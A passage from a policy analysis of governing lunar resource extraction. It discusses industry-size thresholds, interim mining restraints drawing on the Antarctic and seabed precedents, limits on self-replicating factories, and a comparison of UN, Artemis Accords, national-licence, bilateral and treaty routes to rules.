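A narrower definition that counted only industry using space resources would have the opposite problem. Suppose a million tonnes of lunar machinery cost $50 a kilogram to make, and produced goods worth half its own value each year, as American factories roughly do. Its output would be $25 billion, or 0.02 per cent of the world's. If accountants instead valued the machinery at $1,000 a kilogram, the cost of delivering it from Earth, its output would be $500 billion, or about 0.4 per cent. On either figure, the industry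 would pass a million tonnes without reaching the one per cent threshold. That threshold might be early enough to stop one country from overtaking the Earth's economy, but it is much too late to share out the best sites at the lunar south pole.

### Measuring the industry

Physical quantities would be harder to dispute than prices. Spacecraft orbiting the Moon could photograph solar panels and detect the heat that factories give off. Tracking launches would show roughly how much equipment had landed. Comparing the equipment seen at a site with the amount landed there would reveal self-replication, which is difficult to see directly. If a site had 3,000 tonnes of plant and only 500 tonnes had ever landed there, the operators must have made about five-sixths of it on the Moon.

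Such estimates would be rough, but errors matter less when the industry doubles quickly. Underestimating its size by half would delay the trigger by one doubling time, or one year if the industry doubles every year. Underestimating it tenfold would delay the trigger by 3.3 doubling times. Underground or heavily shaded factories would be harder to measure, so inspections under the Outer Space Treaty might still be necessary.

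### Gaming the threshold

A company could avoid the trigger by dividing its factory among several subsidiaries, each just below the limit. Counting the whole industry together would prevent this, but it would give each operator less reason to hold back. If the trigger were the first sale of lunar water, a company could avoid it by storing the water or using it itself. Operators might also move to a country outside the agreement, so the trigger would have to count everyone's plant, including that of countries the agreement did not bind.

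The opposite danger is that companies rush to start operations early. If the later rules exempted existing operators, every company would have a reason to land machines before the trigger was met, even if it had no use for them yet. States could reduce this incentive by announcing in advance that the rules would also apply to sites already in use.

### False alarms

A low threshold will sometimes trigger talks unnecessarily. The International Space Station weighs about 420 tonnes, so an ordinary lunar base could reach 1,000 tonnes without manufacturing any machines. If governments began urgent talks and no industry followed, they might take the next warning less seriously.

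Starting negotiations ten years too late would be much worse than starting ten years too early, though. An early start might waste some meetings and perhaps some credibility, but if the industry doubles every year, a ten-year delay means negotiating with one that is a thousand times larger.

States could reduce both risks by using two thresholds. At 1,000 tonnes of plant, operators would have to report their growth and governments would start talks. The default rule would apply only at a higher threshold, and only if the industry was making most of its own equipment. Governments could also calculate how fast the industry was doubling from two measurements a year apart. If it grew from 1,000 to 1,900 tonnes in that year, it would be doubling about every 13 months, and at that rate it would reach a million tonnes less than eleven years after the first measurement.

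MacAskill also recommends that new laws and institutions expire unless states renew them, perhaps after 20 years. For a space industry, a fixed term could be far too long or needlessly short, depending on how fast the industry grows. In 20 years it would grow 16-fold if it doubled every five years, and about a millionfold if it doubled every year. If a clause instead required renewal after every three doublings, governments would have to decide whether to renew every 15 years in the slow case and every three years in the fast one.

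## What limits could keep choices open while talks continue?

A slow negotiation does less harm if nobody builds a large industry in the meantime. States can arrange this through an interim restraint, a rule that limits or suspends extraction while they negotiate a fuller regime. They did so in Antarctica in 1977, and nobody has mined there in the 49 years since. They also tried it on the deep seabed in 1969, with much less success.

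### How did Antarctica stay closed to mining?

The negotiators of the Antarctic Treaty considered covering minerals in 1959 but decided it was too early. Companies revived the subject by asking about prospecting in the surrounding ocean, and in 1970 the consultative parties, the states that make decisions under the treaty, began discussing minerals. *Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, a chapter of a US State Department handbook, describes this history.

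In October 1977, at a meeting in London, the thirteen parties agreed to urge their own nationals and other states not to explore for minerals or mine them while the parties made progress towards a regime. They also agreed to "endeavour to ensure" that nobody did so. The text, printed in the Dutch treaty series (Tractatenblad, *Verdrag inzake Antarctica*, 1978), sets no deadline or penalty. A New Zealand newspaper, The Press, called the agreement an "embargo" in *Antarctic agreement* (1977), which made it sound stricter than it was.

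The parties agreed to negotiate a regime only in 1981, after working out how to handle the territorial claims. They finished a minerals convention in June 1988. It would have allowed mining under strict conditions, and it defined each stage of the work in physical terms. Prospectors, for example, could take small samples and drill no deeper than 25 metres. No activity could start until the parties judged that it would not cause significant environmental damage.

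The convention could take effect only if every state with a territorial claim joined. In 1989 two of those states, Australia and France, turned against it and pushed for full environmental protection instead, as Tracey recounts in *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*. No state ever ratified the convention.

When the planned regime lapsed, governments could have argued that the 1977 promise had lapsed too. Instead they adopted the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), or Madrid Protocol. Its Article 7 prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research. The ban became binding when the protocol entered into force in January 1998, more than twenty years after the promise.

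The ban does not expire in 2048, although people sometimes think it does. Australian Antarctic Division's *The Madrid Protocol* states that it has no time limit. The procedure for changing it does become easier that year:

1. Until 2048, every consultative party must agree to a change, as the British government's notes to the *Antarctic Act 2013* explain.
2. After that, any one of them can demand a review conference.
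3. The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of all parties, which must include three-quarters of the states that were consultative parties in 1991.
4. An amendment lifting the ban must put a binding mining regime in its place.
5. It takes effect once three-quarters of the consultative parties have ratified it, including every one of the 1991 group.
6. If that has not happened within three years, any party can leave the protocol on two years' notice.

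A country could not leave by this route before about 2053. A five-year delay is useful protection against a mine in the ice, but an industry that doubled every year would grow 32-fold in that time.

Breaches of the Antarctic mining ban would be fairly easy to detect. Observers from any consultative party may inspect all parts of a station, its equipment and its records, and the parties publish the inspection reports. If a dispute about mining lasts more than a year, either side can take it to a tribunal. Nothing comparable exists for the Moon, where a state can ask to visit a rival's base but cannot take the rival to court without its consent.

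### Would the same restraint hold on the Moon?

The promise not to mine Antarctica was easy to keep because nobody was ready to mine there. Nobody is ready to mine the Moon yet either, which is a good reason to seek a similar promise soon.

The unsettled territorial claims probably helped too, because no government could offer a mining company secure title without starting a dispute. This reason doesn't apply well to space, because four governments have already promised companies ownership of what they extract there.

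The agreement also needed only a small group. Its thirteen parties had stations to protect, and they included both the United States and the Soviet Union, so rivalry alone does not rule out restraint. Only five countries have landed on the Moon, so a similar agreement is possible there.

The biggest difference from Antarctica is that lunar bases would have a use for local minerals. Ships can bring fuel to an Antarctic station, but at least 14 space agencies consider using local resources necessary for long missions, according to *Space Mining* (Cambridge University Press). If states copied Article 7 for the Moon, they would make their own bases much more expensive.

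Some geological research in Antarctica used almost the same methods as commercial prospecting, so the Antarctic parties distinguished the two by requiring scientists to give advance notice and make their results freely available. The same problem would arise on the Moon. A company that gave notice, drilled for lunar ice and published the data would count as doing research under this rule, though its survey would lose much of its commercial value.

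### Why did the seabed moratorium carry less weight?

In December 1969 the UN General Assembly (1969) declared that states and companies were "bound to refrain" from exploiting the deep seabed until an international regime existed. It added that no claim to the area or its resources should be recognised. This was much stronger language than the Antarctic parties used eight years later.

The vote on the sea-bed moratorium was 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed* (1969). An American law firm, Nassaman, Waters, Scott, Krueger & Riordan (1969), reported in a letter that developed and developing countries had split sharply in committee, and that the United States would treat the matter as an "important question", which needs a two-thirds majority. The moratorium won 69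 per cent of the votes for and against, so it would have passed under that rule too.

The General Assembly can generally only recommend, even when its wording sounds binding, and the major industrial states did not consider themselves bound by the seabed moratorium. A year later, the UN General Assembly (1970) recognised that the existing law of the high seas had no substantive rules on exploiting the seabed. Companies continued surveying, which the moratorium did not cover, and in 1980 the United States passed its own seabed mining law.

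The Antarctic promise came from the states most able to break it, whereas much of the support for the seabed moratorium came from states that could not mine. Who made the commitment probably matters more than how it was worded. Still, neither restraint had to stop a company that was ready to mine at a profit, and high costs may explain why nobody has mined commercially in either place.

### A temporary ban on large-scale extraction

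In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests delaying widespread extraction in space to keep options open. A treaty could impose the delay, or the leading countries could set a precedent by limiting their own companies. He lists bans on extracting certain types or quantities of resources among the possible restrictions.

To leave room for science and small trials, governments would need to set a numerical limit on digging. Suppose each operator could dig up no more than 1,000 tonnes of lunar soil a year. Filling Interlune's order for three litres of helium-3 would be well within the limit, at around 100 tonnes. NASA's hypothetical factory would exceed it, because building one copy of itself would take about 4,500 tonnes. If the soil were 5 per cent ice, an operator could extract up to 50 tonnes of water a year, which is plenty for a small crew but far too little to refuel large rockets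 regularly.

Digging 1,000 tonnes would leave a pit about a metre deep and 26 metres square. A spacecraft in lunar orbit could photograph the pit in sunlight, though it would have more trouble in the dark craters where the ice is.

The main drawback of such a ban is the lost rocket fuel, and the main obstacle is getting governments to agree. *Space governance*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warns that serious delays can require more agreement than is feasible, because companies want profits and governments worry about their security. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, sees no viable way at present to make even widely accepted space norms legally binding, and thinks no spacefaring country would accept a supranational supervisor. Parallel promises by a few governments, enforced through their own licences, therefore look more realistic than a new treaty with an inspection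 body.

### Using only one-eighth of the solar system

Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, propose a much larger and longer-lasting limit, under which people would use no more than one-eighth of the solar system's exploitable materials while economic growth remains exponential. That total excludes the Sun, and perhaps Jupiter if its gravity makes mining impractical.

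They chose an eighth because it is three doublings from exhaustion, with use going from an eighth to a quarter, then a half, then everything. The world's use of iron has grown by about 3.5 per cent a year since the early industrial revolution, which means doubling every 20 years. At that rate, three doublings would leave 60 years to build an economy that needs no new raw material.

Mining would not reach the limit for a long time. An eighth of the iron in the main asteroid belt is more than a million times the Earth's known reserves of iron ore. At 3.5 per cent growth, iron use would take about 20 doublings, or 400 years, to grow a millionfold. Elvis and Milligan considered stricter limits, such as a sixteenth, but these would depend on longer forecasts, in which small errors in the growth rate produce large errors in the result. Over a century, an economy grows 19-fold at 3 per cent a year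 and 31-fold at 3.5 per cent. If a warning were based on a wrong forecast, people could ignore the next one.

With yearly doubling, the 400 years shrink to 20 and the 60 years of warning to three. The Antarctic Treaty, the fastest of the seven treaties compared earlier, took slightly longer than three years.

The calculation behind the one-eighth limit starts with a space industry that already uses as much iron as the Earth does today. A 100-tonne factory would need about 50 doublings to reach an eighth of the asteroid belt's iron, but only 13 to reach a million tonnes. The limit would therefore come far too late to stop anyone from gaining a lasting lead. It also applies to humanity as a whole, so one country could take the entire eighth.

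A one-eighth limit looks more useful when applied to particular places. Elvis and Milligan suggest measuring use by surface area on planets and large moons and by mass in the asteroid belt, with one-eighth as the default for each. Operators could exceed the limit in one place if they used less of a comparable place. On the Moon's most sunlit peaks, which cover about one square kilometre, the limit would be 12.5 hectares. For a billion tonnes of polar ice, it would be 125 million tonnes. The industry described earlier would reach that limit after 20 years and use up the ice after 23.

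Governments would have to agree on which places are comparable, since an operator might offer to spare a worthless plain in return for the use of a whole ridge. They would also need a much better survey of the solar system. At about 15 planetary missions a decade, it would take 130 years to visit each of its nearly 200 round worlds once.

*Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025), a critique of conservation proposals for space, observes that these proposals rely on precedents such as the Antarctic Treaty and the US Wilderness Act to show that they are feasible. This is a fair point, since Elvis and Milligan borrow their idea of wilderness from the 1964 Act, which Congress passed for land the United States already governed.

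### Limits on machines that copy themselves

80,000 Hours describes an extreme case of self-replication, in which small, fast probes build settlements and more probes wherever they land. They could quickly claim much of the reachable universe, and the decision to launch them might be hard to reverse. A self-replicating lunar factory would be far more modest but would pose the same basic problem, so governments could regulate self-replication instead of mining.

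One limit would be a rule that at least 5 per cent of the mass of every new machine come from Earth. As calculated earlier, deliveries of 1,000 tonnes a year would then limit growth to 20,000 tonnes of plant a year, however large the industry was. The rule would have to cover bulky parts as well as chips, because if chips made up a thousandth of a machine's mass, one hidden tonne would be enough for 1,000 tonnes of plant.

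Copying is harder to define. A base needs spare parts, and a workshop that can make every spare part can make a whole new machine. Governments could let bases make parts for repairs but forbid them to add manufacturing machines, such as furnaces, 3D printers and assembly robots. Inspectors would need to count those machines, and an unexplained gap between the mass on site and the mass landed would be a warning sign.

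The rule would mainly need the consent of the countries that license the factories and supply their parts. It could end once states had agreed on terms for self-replicating industry. Until then, it would rule out the kind of cheap growth Metzger and colleagues hoped for, but a company that only wanted to mine ice could carry on. Its main advantage is that it would apply from the first copy, when the industry might weigh only 100 tonnes.

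### Licences with an end date and a boundary

The United States plans to put a 100-kilowatt nuclear reactor near the Moon's south pole by 2030. *Return to the Moon* (2026) finds no sign in the plans that the reactor or the buildings around it would be temporary. It quotes the space lawyer Michelle Hanlon, who says the first country to arrive would in effect draw "a line on the lunar map".

A government could limit this effect by, for example, licensing an operation for ten years on one square kilometre. It could do so under national law without waiting for a treaty, and other countries could check the boundary from orbit. The licence would expire unless the government renewed it. Finance would cost more, since a reactor or furnace might last much longer than its licence.

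Governments might not keep licences short. According to Phenomenal World, the American communications regulator extended satellite licences from 10 to 15 years in 2002, and the following year it dropped a rule against selling unused licences for profit. An industry that doubled every year would grow about 1,000-fold under a 10-year licence and about 33,000-fold under a 15-year one.

The operator's own government would also decide on renewal, and it might want the operator to stay. Other countries would be better protected if renewal required their consent, or at least a public hearing of their objections.

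### Consent before claiming other stars

MacAskill proposes that any new space law or treaty include a clause requiring international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims resources there. Alternatively, the clause could allow only missions that other countries had verified as scientific. He thinks its supporters might meet little resistance.

80,000 Hours argues that governments should agree more readily to give up such distant gains, because any particular country is less likely than humanity to last long enough to enjoy them. But it admits that this may not work in practice. The main space powers rejected the Moon Agreement, for example, even when mining seemed at least thirty years away.

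The clause would cost today's companies nothing. But nobody could recall a fast probe after launch, so other countries would need to inspect launch facilities beforehand, and they might not know where to look if the probe were small. The clause also wouldn't protect the lunar ice.

### Should an interim deal expire?

MacAskill thinks expiry clauses are particularly useful for questions people do not yet know how to answer, including how to use space resources. His main example is Intelsat, a satellite network that began under interim agreements in 1964.

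Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains the bargain. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 percentage points, so the United States had to win some European support. In return, it promised to renegotiate the terms later. Under the permanent agreements, its vote could not exceed 40 per cent, and the American company that managed the network lost that role.

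Intelsat's interim agreement set a timetable for its replacement but no expiry date. Under the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), Intelsat's governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969. The United States then had three months to call a conference, and members aimed to have new terms in force by January 1970. Article XV kept the old terms in force until the new ones replaced them. Verdragenbank's *Agreement Establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1964) lists the replacement date as 12 February 1973, three years later than planned.

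The United States could therefore have kept its majority for longer by stalling, but it wanted to win goodwill during the Cold War, and the network needed ground stations in other countries. The leader in a self-sufficient lunar industry would depend much less on others' cooperation.

Temporary terms can also create permanent advantages. The 1964 Intelsat agreement required any later deal to protect members' investments. Phenomenal World argues that Intelsat helped the United States turn its early lead into internationally recognised rights to orbital positions.

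States could let space mining licences lapse automatically but keep restraints on mining in force until they agree on a replacement, with compulsory reviews along the way. An operator whose licence ends on a fixed date has a reason to help agree on what comes next, whereas countries that want to mine can simply wait out a ban that ends on a fixed date.

A review could depend on both a date and an event. MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) includes a draft interim treaty for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Permanent terms would be due within five years of AGI's development or by 2045, whichever came first, and an expert committee could decide whether AGI had been developed. A space treaty could set a similar deadline, using the first self-copying factory as the event.

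### What if someone cheats, or the industry stays small?

MacAskill is fairly hopeful that countries could keep each other in check. Industrial growth is visible and takes time, so if a government broke its promise, its rivals would probably respond in kind. Whether that threat is enough depends on how fast they could respond.

Suppose one country breaks a ban with a 100-tonne factory that doubles every year. If a rival takes three years to notice, protest and land its own 100-tonne factory, the defector will already have 800 tonnes. If both then draw on the same resource and grow at the same rate, the defector ends up with 89 per cent of it. With a one-year delay, its share falls to 67 per cent. If the factories double every five years, the defector gets only about 60 per cent even with a three-year delay.

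Countries that obey a ban could protect themselves by building and testing factories on Earth and keeping them ready for launch. This would make cheating less rewarding, but it would also bring every country closer to being able to cheat.

The table shows how each measure would perform in two cases: a defector starts with 100 tonnes and doubles that every year, or the industry never grows large.

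| Measure | Against the fast defector | If the industry stays small |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes of soil a year | Broken in the first year, while the plant is still small | Delays the sale of lunar rocket fuel |
| One-eighth of the belt's iron | Not reached for about 50 years | Never matters |
| Limit on self-copying | Broken by the first copy | Makes expanding a base more expensive |
| Ten-year licence | Allows growth of about 1,000-fold | Makes finance more expensive |
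| One-square-kilometre site | Full in six to seven years, at the density of NASA's design | Leaves room for others at little cost |
| Consent beyond the solar system | Too late once a probe has left | Costs nothing |
| Interim deal lasting as long as Intelsat's | Allows growth of about 360-fold | Gives latecomers a chance of better terms |

The limits on digging and copying work best against a country that breaks the agreement, because other countries would have a clear breach to respond to while its industry was still small. None of the measures would physically stop that country.

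If the industry stays small, the main danger is that a temporary ban becomes permanent by default. Governments that hope to mine the Moon may remember that the 1977 promise not to mine Antarctica was meant to last only until countries agreed on rules for mining there.

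## Which route could produce rules soonest?

Governments could bind mining companies soonest by attaching conditions to the licences they issue. The few countries that can send machines to the Moon could do this within about two years, without waiting for others to agree. The United Nations may finish principles on space resources by the end of 2027, but they would not be binding. A treaty might take until the late 2030s unless the leading space powers pushed for it.

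Rules agreed quickly are little use if they leave out China or the United States, or if a company can safely ignore them. A comparison of the routes therefore has to cover how soon each would take effect, which states it would cover, whether it would bind those states, and what anyone could do to a company that broke the rules.

### The United Nations principles

The UN's outer space committee, COPUOS, gave its working group on space resources a plan that runs to 2027, according to UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*. The group agreed on its methods and began collecting governments' views in 2022, and held an international conference in 2024. The plan scheduled discussion of principles for 2025, drafting for 2026 and completion for 2027. COPUOS's *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025) came out ahead of schedule,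 in March 2025.

The group's mandate is to produce "initial recommended principles", so the product will be advice. The group may also recommend next steps, such as developing rules or ways to share benefits, but it has no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

In July 2025 the group's chair and vice-chair, Freeland and Ahmed, in *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, sorted the provisions by how much support they had. Members broadly accepted the ideas behind nine principles, including non-appropriation, peaceful use, information-sharing and the duty of states to authorise and supervise companies. They had no common understanding on whether:

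- extraction counts as national appropriation;
- an operator may declare a temporary safety zone;
- states must give notice before mining starts;
- a state must consult those it might harm before going ahead, even if they haven't asked;
- miners must avoid depleting the resources at a site;
- commercial mining must not interfere with scientific work already under way.

Benefit-sharing, international licensing, registration and dispute settlement appeared only in a list of subjects for a possible later revision, and members had not agreed on that list either.

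The better-supported provisions were also unfinished. States had yet to choose between "shall" and "should". One phrase still in brackets would exclude solar energy from the definition of space resources, so the principles might not apply to a company that occupied a sunlit ridge only to collect solar power.

In October 2025, Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) still listed the sentence on extraction among the provisions that lacked a common understanding. Freeland published a consolidated draft in September 2026. Ünüvar reports that it selected, combined or removed earlier alternatives, but states can still change it.

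After expert meetings in 2024, Modern Diplomacy's *Space Resources 2024* (2024) described a "grand bargain" as within reach that would support private companies while protecting essential public policies. Two Russian scholars, Vylegzhanin and Muntian (2025), expect less in *Space Resource Activities in the UN*, where they consider the draft a compromise that could win broad support without settling the main disagreements. The list of unsettled issues above suggests they are right.

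The group aims to reach consensus by 2027, according to its chair's April 2026 report in the United Nations transcript. It allowed for up to six extra meetings before the legal subcommittee meets in April 2027. An extra meeting in September 2025 was due to last an hour and a half. Six meetings of that length would total nine hours, for a committee that had 104 members in 2025, according to NSS's *Key Themes from the 68th Session of COPUOS* (2025). Budget shortfalls also forced the UN's space office to limit itself to core events, according to Jardine's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025).

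If nobody blocks the text, the General Assembly could adopt it in December 2027. A delay of several years would not be unusual. COPUOS took nine years, from 2010 to 2019, to agree on 21 voluntary guidelines for keeping space activities sustainable.

One advantage of slow consensus is that its results tend to last. A principle that China, Russia and the United States had all accepted would be harder to disown than one written by a single camp. Governments could also write it into their own laws, as the United States did with the principles on satellite photography.

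### The Artemis Accords

The Accords were much quicker. NASA announced them in May 2020, and eight countries signed that October. Türkiye became the 71st signatory on 31 August 2026, according to NASA (2026). *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (Shaw, 2026) reports that Uzbekistan became the 77th seven weeks later. The signatories include three of the five countries that have landed on the Moon: the United States, India and Japan.

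The signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The UN working group considered almost the same sentence but reached no common understanding on it. The signatories also promise to tell the UN about their extraction and to help develop international rules, including through COPUOS.

The Accords apply to the work of civil space agencies. A signatory should pass the principles on to companies acting on its behalf, for example through contracts, but the Accords don't cover a company mining on its own account. The promise to share scientific data doesn't apply to such a company either.

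Contracts could give the principles some force over companies that work for NASA. The agency could, for example, refuse to pay a contractor that landed too close to someone else's equipment. NASA says it is putting the Accords into practice at its planned Moon base, and it has invited every signatory to take part. According to NASA, representatives of 30 countries joined American officials for technical talks in May 2026, so the signatories already have a forum for agreeing on details such as notice periods.

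China and Russia object to the Artemis Accords' safety zones, but also to how the Accords were drafted and their position on extraction. The United States wrote the text with a few partners outside the UN, and later signatories must accept it unchanged. By signing, a country also accepts the American view that Article II of the Outer Space Treaty permits resource extraction, a question the UN has not settled. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Shaping Space Governance* warns that groups of countries working under different rules could misunderstand each other or worse. This seems a serious risk at the lunar south pole, where both groups plan to land. More signatures will not reduce it much unless China signs.

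### The Hague Building Blocks

Between 2016 and 2019 a group of officials, companies, academics and campaigners met in the Netherlands to design a regime for space mining. Space Settlement Progress' *Building Blocks for Space Resource Activities* carried the announcement that the group, the Hague International Space Resources Governance Working Group, had adopted its proposals. Three of them matter most here:

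- **Priority rights.** An operator registers a site and gets the first right to search for and recover resources there. The right covers a maximum area for a maximum period, and other countries recognise it.
- **An international registry.** The registry records these rights, and a public database holds information about the operations.
- **Adaptive governance.** States regulate each activity when the technology and practice exist, and don't try to settle everything in advance.

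The Building Blocks encourage benefit-sharing but would not require operators to pay other countries.

Priority rights would fill a gap in national mining laws, which cannot stop a foreign company from digging in the same place. But the Building Blocks don't set a maximum area or period for these rights. On the Moon's most sunlit peaks, a single right covering one square kilometre could take up all the ground. Companies might also register sites they had no plans to use, as governments and companies did with satellite positions.

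As a partial answer, *Res Lunar* (2020), a set of policy recommendations, proposes that countries list the resources too scarce for "first come first served", such as the sunlit peaks, and ask COPUOS to endorse the list each year. Water ice could stay on the list until surveys confirm an agreed tonnage.

Adaptive governance would avoid mistakes like the nickel formula in the first seabed rules, but it depends on states acting in time. If they revised the rules every five years and the industry doubled every year, the industry would be 32 times as large at each revision as it was at the previous one.

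The Hague group had no power to adopt law, so its ideas need another route to take effect. One opened in November 2024, when Luxembourg and the Netherlands gave the UN working group a joint paper with the same title as the Hague text, *Building blocks for the development of an international framework* (2024).

### Conditions in national licences

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty already obliges each state to authorise and continuously supervise its companies. A government could therefore require a miner to publish where and when it will operate, limit its safety zone, share its ice measurements and report how much machinery it has on the Moon. Secure World Foundation's *3rd Session of the OEWG on PAROS in All Its Aspects* (2026), a statement to UN talks on preventing an arms race in space, suggests that this duty to supervise may include some information-sharing.

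National regulators can make rules quickly. In September 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission voted to require operators to remove satellites from low orbit within five years of finishing their missions, replacing a 25-year guideline. The rule applied to satellites launched from September 2024, including foreign ones that served American customers.

A launching state can regulate foreign miners in a similar way. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews most payloads on commercial American rockets and can block one that would endanger public safety, national security or foreign policy, or breach US treaty obligations. When the Japanese company ispace sends cargo to the Moon on Starship, it will need American as well as Japanese approval. If the United States does come to have around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity, few operators outside China and Russia could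 avoid its conditions.

Of the possible routes, national law gives the most power over a company that ignores the rules. The company's government can fine it, withdraw its licence, stop its next launch or seize its assets on Earth. But control over launches weakens as a factory on the Moon makes more of its own parts, because machines built there don't need a launch licence.

The American mining law also has no licence that officials could attach conditions to. The FAA could use its payload review for a while, but that review happens before launch and gives the agency little basis for supervising a mine for ten years. Congress would probably need to give some agency that job. Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates already license mining, so they could add conditions sooner.

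National laws have come faster than UN texts, but so far they have mostly given companies rights. Israel saw the 2015 American law as a sign of change in who makes space law and how. A government that wants its companies to win may set weak conditions, and companies can move to a country with weaker ones. A government would find strict conditions easier to defend at home if its rivals adopted the same ones.

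### An understanding between the United States and China

Two governments could agree on matching conditions much faster than 104 could. The best precedent is the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which was meant to stop dangerous encounters between their navies. Washington proposed talks in 1968 and Moscow accepted in 1970. They negotiated the agreement in two rounds between October 1971 and May 1972, and it took effect on signature, without a Senate vote. The two sides agreed on signals, warnings of dangerous exercises and regular meetings to discuss incidents, but never on a minimum distance between ships.

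A lunar version could cover advance notice of landings, a way to contact each other's operators, and a limit on how close a lander may come to the other country's equipment. Both countries would benefit even if neither trusted the other, since a large lander can damage a neighbour's solar panels by accident.

American law makes this harder, because Congress has restricted NASA from working bilaterally with China since 2011. The restriction does not cover the State Department, which could lead the talks, and NASA still exchanged data with China in 2021 about the orbits of their Mars spacecraft. Politics is probably the larger obstacle, because each government presents the Moon as a race against the other.

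Such an agreement would cover the two most ambitious lunar programmes, and each government could enforce it against its own companies. If one side broke it, the other could only protest or retaliate. Countries left out might suspect the two of dividing the best sites between themselves. Publishing the terms and letting others join would help, but it would not give those countries a say in the terms.

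### A framework treaty with technical annexes

A framework treaty puts general duties in the main text and the details in annexes that states can change without ratifying the treaty again. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments work similarly. Civil aviation is another example, and it got started faster.

In November 1944, delegates from more than fifty countries met in Chicago and finished a convention on civil aviation in just over five weeks. It entered into force in April 1947. The council of the organisation it created can adopt or amend a technical annex by a two-thirds vote, and the annex or amendment takes effect unless a majority of member states object. A country that cannot comply must report how its rules differ. The delegates were quick partly because they set aside the commercial question of which airlines could fly where, and countries later settled most of that in bilateral agreements.

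A space treaty could similarly put safety distances, notice periods and data formats in annexes and leave out the question of who gets the ice. Annexes could also help negotiators deal with later discoveries. In *Resource Extraction in Outer Space*, Charlotte Verdon, a judicial fellow at the International Court of Justice, points out that the seabed rules in UNCLOS covered only minerals. Its negotiators did not know about the organisms that live on chemicals in the deep sea.

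Governments may still refuse to let others change their obligations, as the United States did over the 1982 seabed rules. The United States would be more likely to accept annexes that could set only technical standards, not limits on how much a company extracts. This restriction would make the treaty easier to join but much weaker against a fast-growing industry.

If the General Assembly decided in December 2027 to negotiate such a treaty, it would take effect in mid-2038 at the pace of the BBNJ Agreement, which took 10.6 years from the equivalent decision to entry into force. At the pace of the formal talks on the Outer Space Treaty, it would take effect in early 2029. The later date is more realistic while the United States opposes new binding agreements on space.

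### What would a minimum package prevent?

Five modest measures appear in some form in most of these proposals: notification, a public registry, shared data, limits on exclusive zones and dispute settlement. Parts of these measures already exist.

**Notification.** Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to tell the UN, the public and scientists about their activities in space, as far as feasible and practicable. IISL (2026) sent COPUOS an expert report on this duty before its 2026 legal session. Article XI sets no deadline, so a state could announce a mine after landing the machines. A package would need to require advance notice, perhaps a year before launch.

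The UN keeps a register of objects that states launch into space. A robot built on the Moon was never launched, so a self-replicating factory could multiply without adding an entry. The July 2025 draft listed the registration of objects made from space resources as a possible subject for later work. A public registry of these objects would be one of the most useful provisions for a self-replicating industry, because governments could compare the registered machinery with images from orbit.

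If the first company to survey a crater had to publish its ice measurements, later arrivals would not need to repeat the survey. Companies would object to giving away information they had paid for, so a delay of a year or two before publication might be a fair compromise.

Giving exclusive zones a maximum radius and an expiry date would stop an operator from closing a whole region in the name of safety. The smallest sites would also need rules on taking turns or sharing equipment, because any workable zone there would cover everything of value.

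**Dispute settlement.** The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague has had rules for space disputes since 2011, but both sides must agree to use them. Governments could require companies to agree as a condition of their licences. Courts in about 170 countries could then enforce an arbitration award against a company's assets on Earth without a new treaty.

Suppose two companies want the same ice in a crater at the south pole. Under the package, each would know when and where the other planned to land. The first company could not close off the whole crater, and the second could take a dispute about dust or access to arbitrators. The package would probably prevent most accidents and many of the disputes that might draw in governments.

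The package includes no cap on extraction, so the companies could dig until the ice was gone. If the first company had a two-year lead and both doubled their plant every year, the first could still end up with 80 per cent of the ice. The package also includes no payment to countries that cannot reach the Moon, and a state that stayed outside could ignore all of it. Governments might accept it quickly because it is so limited.

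### How do the routes compare?

The dates below assume that governments start in early 2027 and that nobody lands a self-replicating factory first.

| Route | Within two years | Within five years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN principles | Adopted, if consensus holds | Talks on rules for notice or registration | A treaty text, if the main powers want one |
| Artemis Accords | Shared notice periods and zone sizes | Practice tested at the Moon base | Settled custom among signatories, still disputed by others |
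| National licences | Conditions in a few countries | Matching conditions in most launching states | Detailed supervision, or competition to weaken it |
| US–China understanding | Notice of landings and a contact channel | Limits on zones and exchange of data | Other countries join, or both sides abandon it |
| Framework treaty | A decision to negotiate | A text, or entry into force with strong support | Probably still awaiting entry into force at the BBNJ pace |

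National licences are the fastest route and give the most power over companies, while the UN route has the widest coverage. Launching states could also combine the routes by putting the minimum package into their licences now, using UN principles to keep the conditions similar across countries, and moving the same terms into a treaty later.

| Route | Time to effect | States covered | Binding force | Power over a company that ignores the rules |
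|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN principles | December 2027 at the earliest | All UN members, including China and the United States | None | None, unless governments write them into law |
| Artemis Accords | In effect since 2020 | 77 signatories, without China or Russia | None | Loss of contracts with space agencies |
| National licences | One to two years | Each state that adopts them, plus foreign users of its rockets | Binding on companies | Fines, refused launches, seizure of assets |
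| US–China understanding | Under a year once talks begin | Two | Binding if they choose | Each government controls its own companies |
| Framework treaty | 2029 to 2038 | Those that ratify it | Binding, with some room to opt out of annexes | Through national licences, backed by pressure from other parties |
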